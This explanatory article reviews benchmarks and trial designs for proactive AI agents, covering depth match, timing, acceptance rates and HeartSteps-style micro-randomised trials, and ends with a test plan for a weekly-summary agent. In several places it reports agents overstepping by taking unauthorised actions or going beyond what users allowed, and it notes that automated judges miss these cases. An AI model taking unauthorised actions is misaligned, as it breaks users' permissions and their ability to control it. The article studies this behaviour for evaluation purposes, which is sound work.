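The scheduling scores probably understate how well the models prioritized. Across all the combinations, the agents attended to the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly put off the other in only 11%. An agent that dealt with the purchase and came back to the warranty on Sunday without explicitly putting it off would score zero. The harness also made a large difference, as Opus 5 scored 62.2% in OpenClaw and 41.1% in Claude Code. Each scenario has only one clash, so all these percentages come from ten situations, however often the researchers repeated them.

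Depth match hardly separates good agents from bad ones. The smallest Qwen model did little useful work, yet its depth-match score was only about ten points below that of Opus 5. In many of the mismatches, the agent fell short of what the user had asked for rather than overstepping. When the user had told the agent to finish a task, the agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%.

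The automated judges' trust ratings correlated strongly with task capability (0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with depth match (0.23). They rated Opus 5 highly even though it did too much or too little in nearly half of its tasks. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated judges often miss such misjudgements, whereas the 30 people in their study trusted an agent much less after one unauthorised action. This is plausible, but the people and the judges rated different material, and much of what the judges missed was the agent doing too little. Showing both groups the same logs would be a better test. Meanwhile, testers should check for overstepping by comparing the agent's actions with its permissions, which doesn't require a judge's opinion.

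The two judges also disagreed with each other about how often agents had attended to the urgent task. One put it at 31% of runs and the other at 57%, though both ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

Oh and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main runs, which probably lowered the scores. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's task capability in Codex rose from 50 to 59 and its scheduling from 10% to 17%. Its depth match stayed between 51% and 54%, so more reasoning didn't help it judge how far to go.

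### What three other benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Material | What it scores | Best result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProAgentBench* | Over 500 hours of real computer use | Predicting when someone will turn to an AI model, and what for | 64.4% accuracy on timing with prompting alone | Whether the person would have welcomed help |
| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE) | 143 tasks on a simulated phone | Proposals accepted and goals achieved | 42% of goals achieved | Work that takes several days |
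| π-Bench | 100 tasks that start with a vague request | Unstated needs met, and work completed | 67.0% of needs met, 67.6% of work completed | Needless questions |

*ProAgentBench* uses 28,528 events recorded on the computers of volunteers, mostly students. About a quarter of the events involved an AI model. In the timing test, a model sees the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person is about to use an AI model. The researchers chose moments without a request that closely resemble the moments with one, and the published scores imply that each kind makes up about half the test. An agent that always stepped in would therefore have about 50% accuracy and an F1 score of about 0.67. DeepSeek-V3.2, the most accurate model with prompting alone, had an F1 score of only about 0.70. Qwen3-VL-Plus stepped in almost every time, with 97% recall and 52% precision.

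The models were also poor at predicting what people would ask for. With prompting alone, they chose the right category of request at most 38% of the time. Looking up information accounts for 35% of requests in the full dataset, so always guessing that category would do almost as well if the test has the same mix. In a separate comparison, giving models a structured memory of the user's habits raised their accuracy at choosing the category from 31% to 40%.

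Real data was more useful than synthetic data for training. Training a small Llama model on 741 recorded examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 74% on timing and from 32% to 42% on the category of request. The same number of synthetic examples raised these figures to only 62% and 35%. One reason may be that people use AI models in bursts separated by long gaps, while a language model that simulated their decisions spread its requests more evenly.

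PARE tests the whole interaction, from noticing a need to completing the task. The simulated user has to move between screens to do anything, while the agent can read every app directly. If a roommate texts that the soap has run out, the agent might offer to add soap to a half-finished shopping list. The agent can make changes only after the user accepts its proposal.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each achieved the user's goal in 42% of runs. Claude made a proposal in 13% of turns, and the user accepted 78% of its proposals. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals but achieved the goal in only 37% of runs. A high acceptance rate didn't guarantee success either. Users accepted 64% of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a small model, but it achieved the goal in only 18.5% of runs.

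PARE can also detect when an agent proposes something too early. For example, an agent that has read a whole email may propose a meeting when the user has seen only the first line in a notification. The user may ignore the proposal and open the email first. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B.

Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of PARE's tasks, but all four times on only 18%. The lower figure matters more for a weekly job like the sales summary. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* acknowledges that its simulated users don't get tired of offers or have moods. Real acceptance rates could therefore be quite different.

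*π-Bench* (2026) begins each task with a request, so it tests whether an agent can anticipate the parts of a job that the user leaves out. It simulates five people, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, over 20 sessions each. An agent might need to remember a file-naming convention the user chose in an earlier session. The agent gets credit for an unstated need if it meets the need or asks about it, but not if the user has to bring it up.

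GPT-5.4 did best on unstated needs, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most work, at 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 dealt with only 43.1% of the unstated needs but still completed 61.6% of the work, because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the agent had missed. Removing the earlier sessions lowered the score for unstated needs by 9.5 points on average and completion by only 2.5. So a test that scores only the finished document can miss most of the benefit of anticipation, which is that the user has less to explain. But the score for unstated needs has no penalty for needless questions, so an agent could raise it by asking about everything.

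Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in these three benchmarks, so the results are better evidence of which parts of the job are difficult than of what agents can do now. *AutoBuddy* (November 2026) tests whether always-on agents can find and carry out tasks in a simulated workplace.

### Randomising help at each decision point

None of these benchmarks measures whether stepping in makes a difference to a real person. Health researchers have a method for measuring this, the *micro-randomised trial*, which Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed for improving apps that encourage healthy behaviour. Everyone in the trial gets the app, whereas an ordinary trial might give it to half the participants. At each decision point, the software decides at random whether to send a prompt.

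Because the choice is random, the moments with and without a prompt are alike on average in every other way. The effect of a prompt is then

effect = average outcome after a prompt − average outcome without one

where both averages include only moments when the person was available for a prompt.

The HeartSteps trial used this design for six weeks with 44 adults. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, an app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a short break from sitting, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. It made no suggestions when people were unavailable. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data, this included times when the sensors showed the person was already walking. The trial measured how many steps each person took in the next 30 minutes.

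On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, an increase of 14%, although chance could not quite be ruled out (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66%, but the effect faded, so a test lasting a day or two would have made the app look almost five times as effective as it was over the full six weeks. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* is the protocol for the trial's successor, which ran for a year.

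To find the best time to send a prompt, researchers have to randomise the time as well as whether to send it. In a toothbrushing trial, the system decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and scheduled it using times the participants had given. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) found that people often brushed at quite different times from those they had given. Some prompts arrived after they had finished, and when people did brush after a prompt, the average delay was 2.2 hours.

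### The missing outcome

HeartSteps could use this method because researchers agreed that steps were a sensible thing to count. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of timing for always-on assistants such as smart glasses, Tao An (2026) argues that open-ended assistance has no equivalent measure. Such an assistant might give directions one minute and remind the wearer of a name the next, and no single count covers both. Developers therefore have no shared, validated reward for training an agent to decide when to step in.

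The survey partly attributes this to two groups of researchers rarely citing each other. From 1999 to 2017, people who studied interruptions worked out carefully how much harm interruptions do, but had no software that could do much for the user. Researchers who have built capable agents since 2024 have accounted for only parts of that harm, such as false alarms or mental effort. Tao An proposes a benchmark that assigns an explicit penalty to interruptions. In a trial run on labels covering 131.5 hours, its measures distinguished between different reference strategies. But someone still has to choose the penalty, which is as hard to estimate as the values in the earlier Monday calculations.

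The argument is strongest for an assistant that might help with anything. A narrower agent can be judged by an outcome that most people would accept. For the sales summary, this could be whether the user had the right figures when the meeting started, and how many minutes they spent getting them. Both are incomplete measures of benefit, as is a step count.

### A test plan for the Monday summary

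A developer could test the Monday agent with 60 volunteers who each need a weekly summary. For the first several weeks, the agent makes predictions and writes drafts at every decision point, on all weekdays and during holidays, but doesn't show them to the users. The developer compares the predictions with the requests that arrive, and once a week asks each user about a few randomly chosen moments to find needs that never became requests. This measures precision, recall, timing and calibration while taking very little of anyone's time.

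Next, the developer tests the agent in a simulated office where things go wrong. The manager might cancel the meeting, someone might correct a figure after the agent has finished, a client might join the mailing list, or the user might withdraw a permission. The developer should run each case many times, because PARE's results suggest that an agent can succeed once and fail on the next attempt. The developer then checks the action log against the permission record, and counts separately how often the agent did too much and how often it did too little.

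The agent then goes into a 13-week micro-randomised trial. Each Monday, each user has an equal chance of getting one of three versions:

- an agent that waits for a request;
- a timer that delivers the summary at 8:30;
- the proactive agent, which decides whether and when to offer a draft.

The timer is an important comparison because it takes a minute to set up and needs no predictions. The proactive agent should do better mainly in unusual weeks, such as when the user is away or the meeting has moved, so the trial has to include some. None of the versions may email the team without permission.

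The software should warn users when they will have to ask for the summary themselves, as in the earlier test that withheld the offer. The warning should come on Friday. A message on Monday morning would remind users to ask, so the test would not measure one of the benefits of an agent that acts first.

The main outcomes are whether the user had correct figures at the start of the meeting and how many minutes they spent on the summary, including time spent dismissing offers and fixing mistakes. The developer should compare the first weeks with the last, because the benefit may fade, as it did in HeartSteps. The results should still include people who switch the agent off.

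The trial would cover 780 Mondays, or 260 for each version. If the minutes people spend each Monday have a standard deviation of ten, and the Mondays are treated as independent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 minutes between two versions. A single user would need 15 years to provide as much data. Even if the proactive agent never oversteps in 260 Mondays, its true rate of overstepping could be slightly above 1%, so separate software should continue to block unauthorised emails after the trial.

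The developer should decide in advance what result would justify using the agent, such as saving at least three minutes a week compared with waiting to be asked. If the agent passes that test but does no better than the timer, the developer should give users the timer instead.
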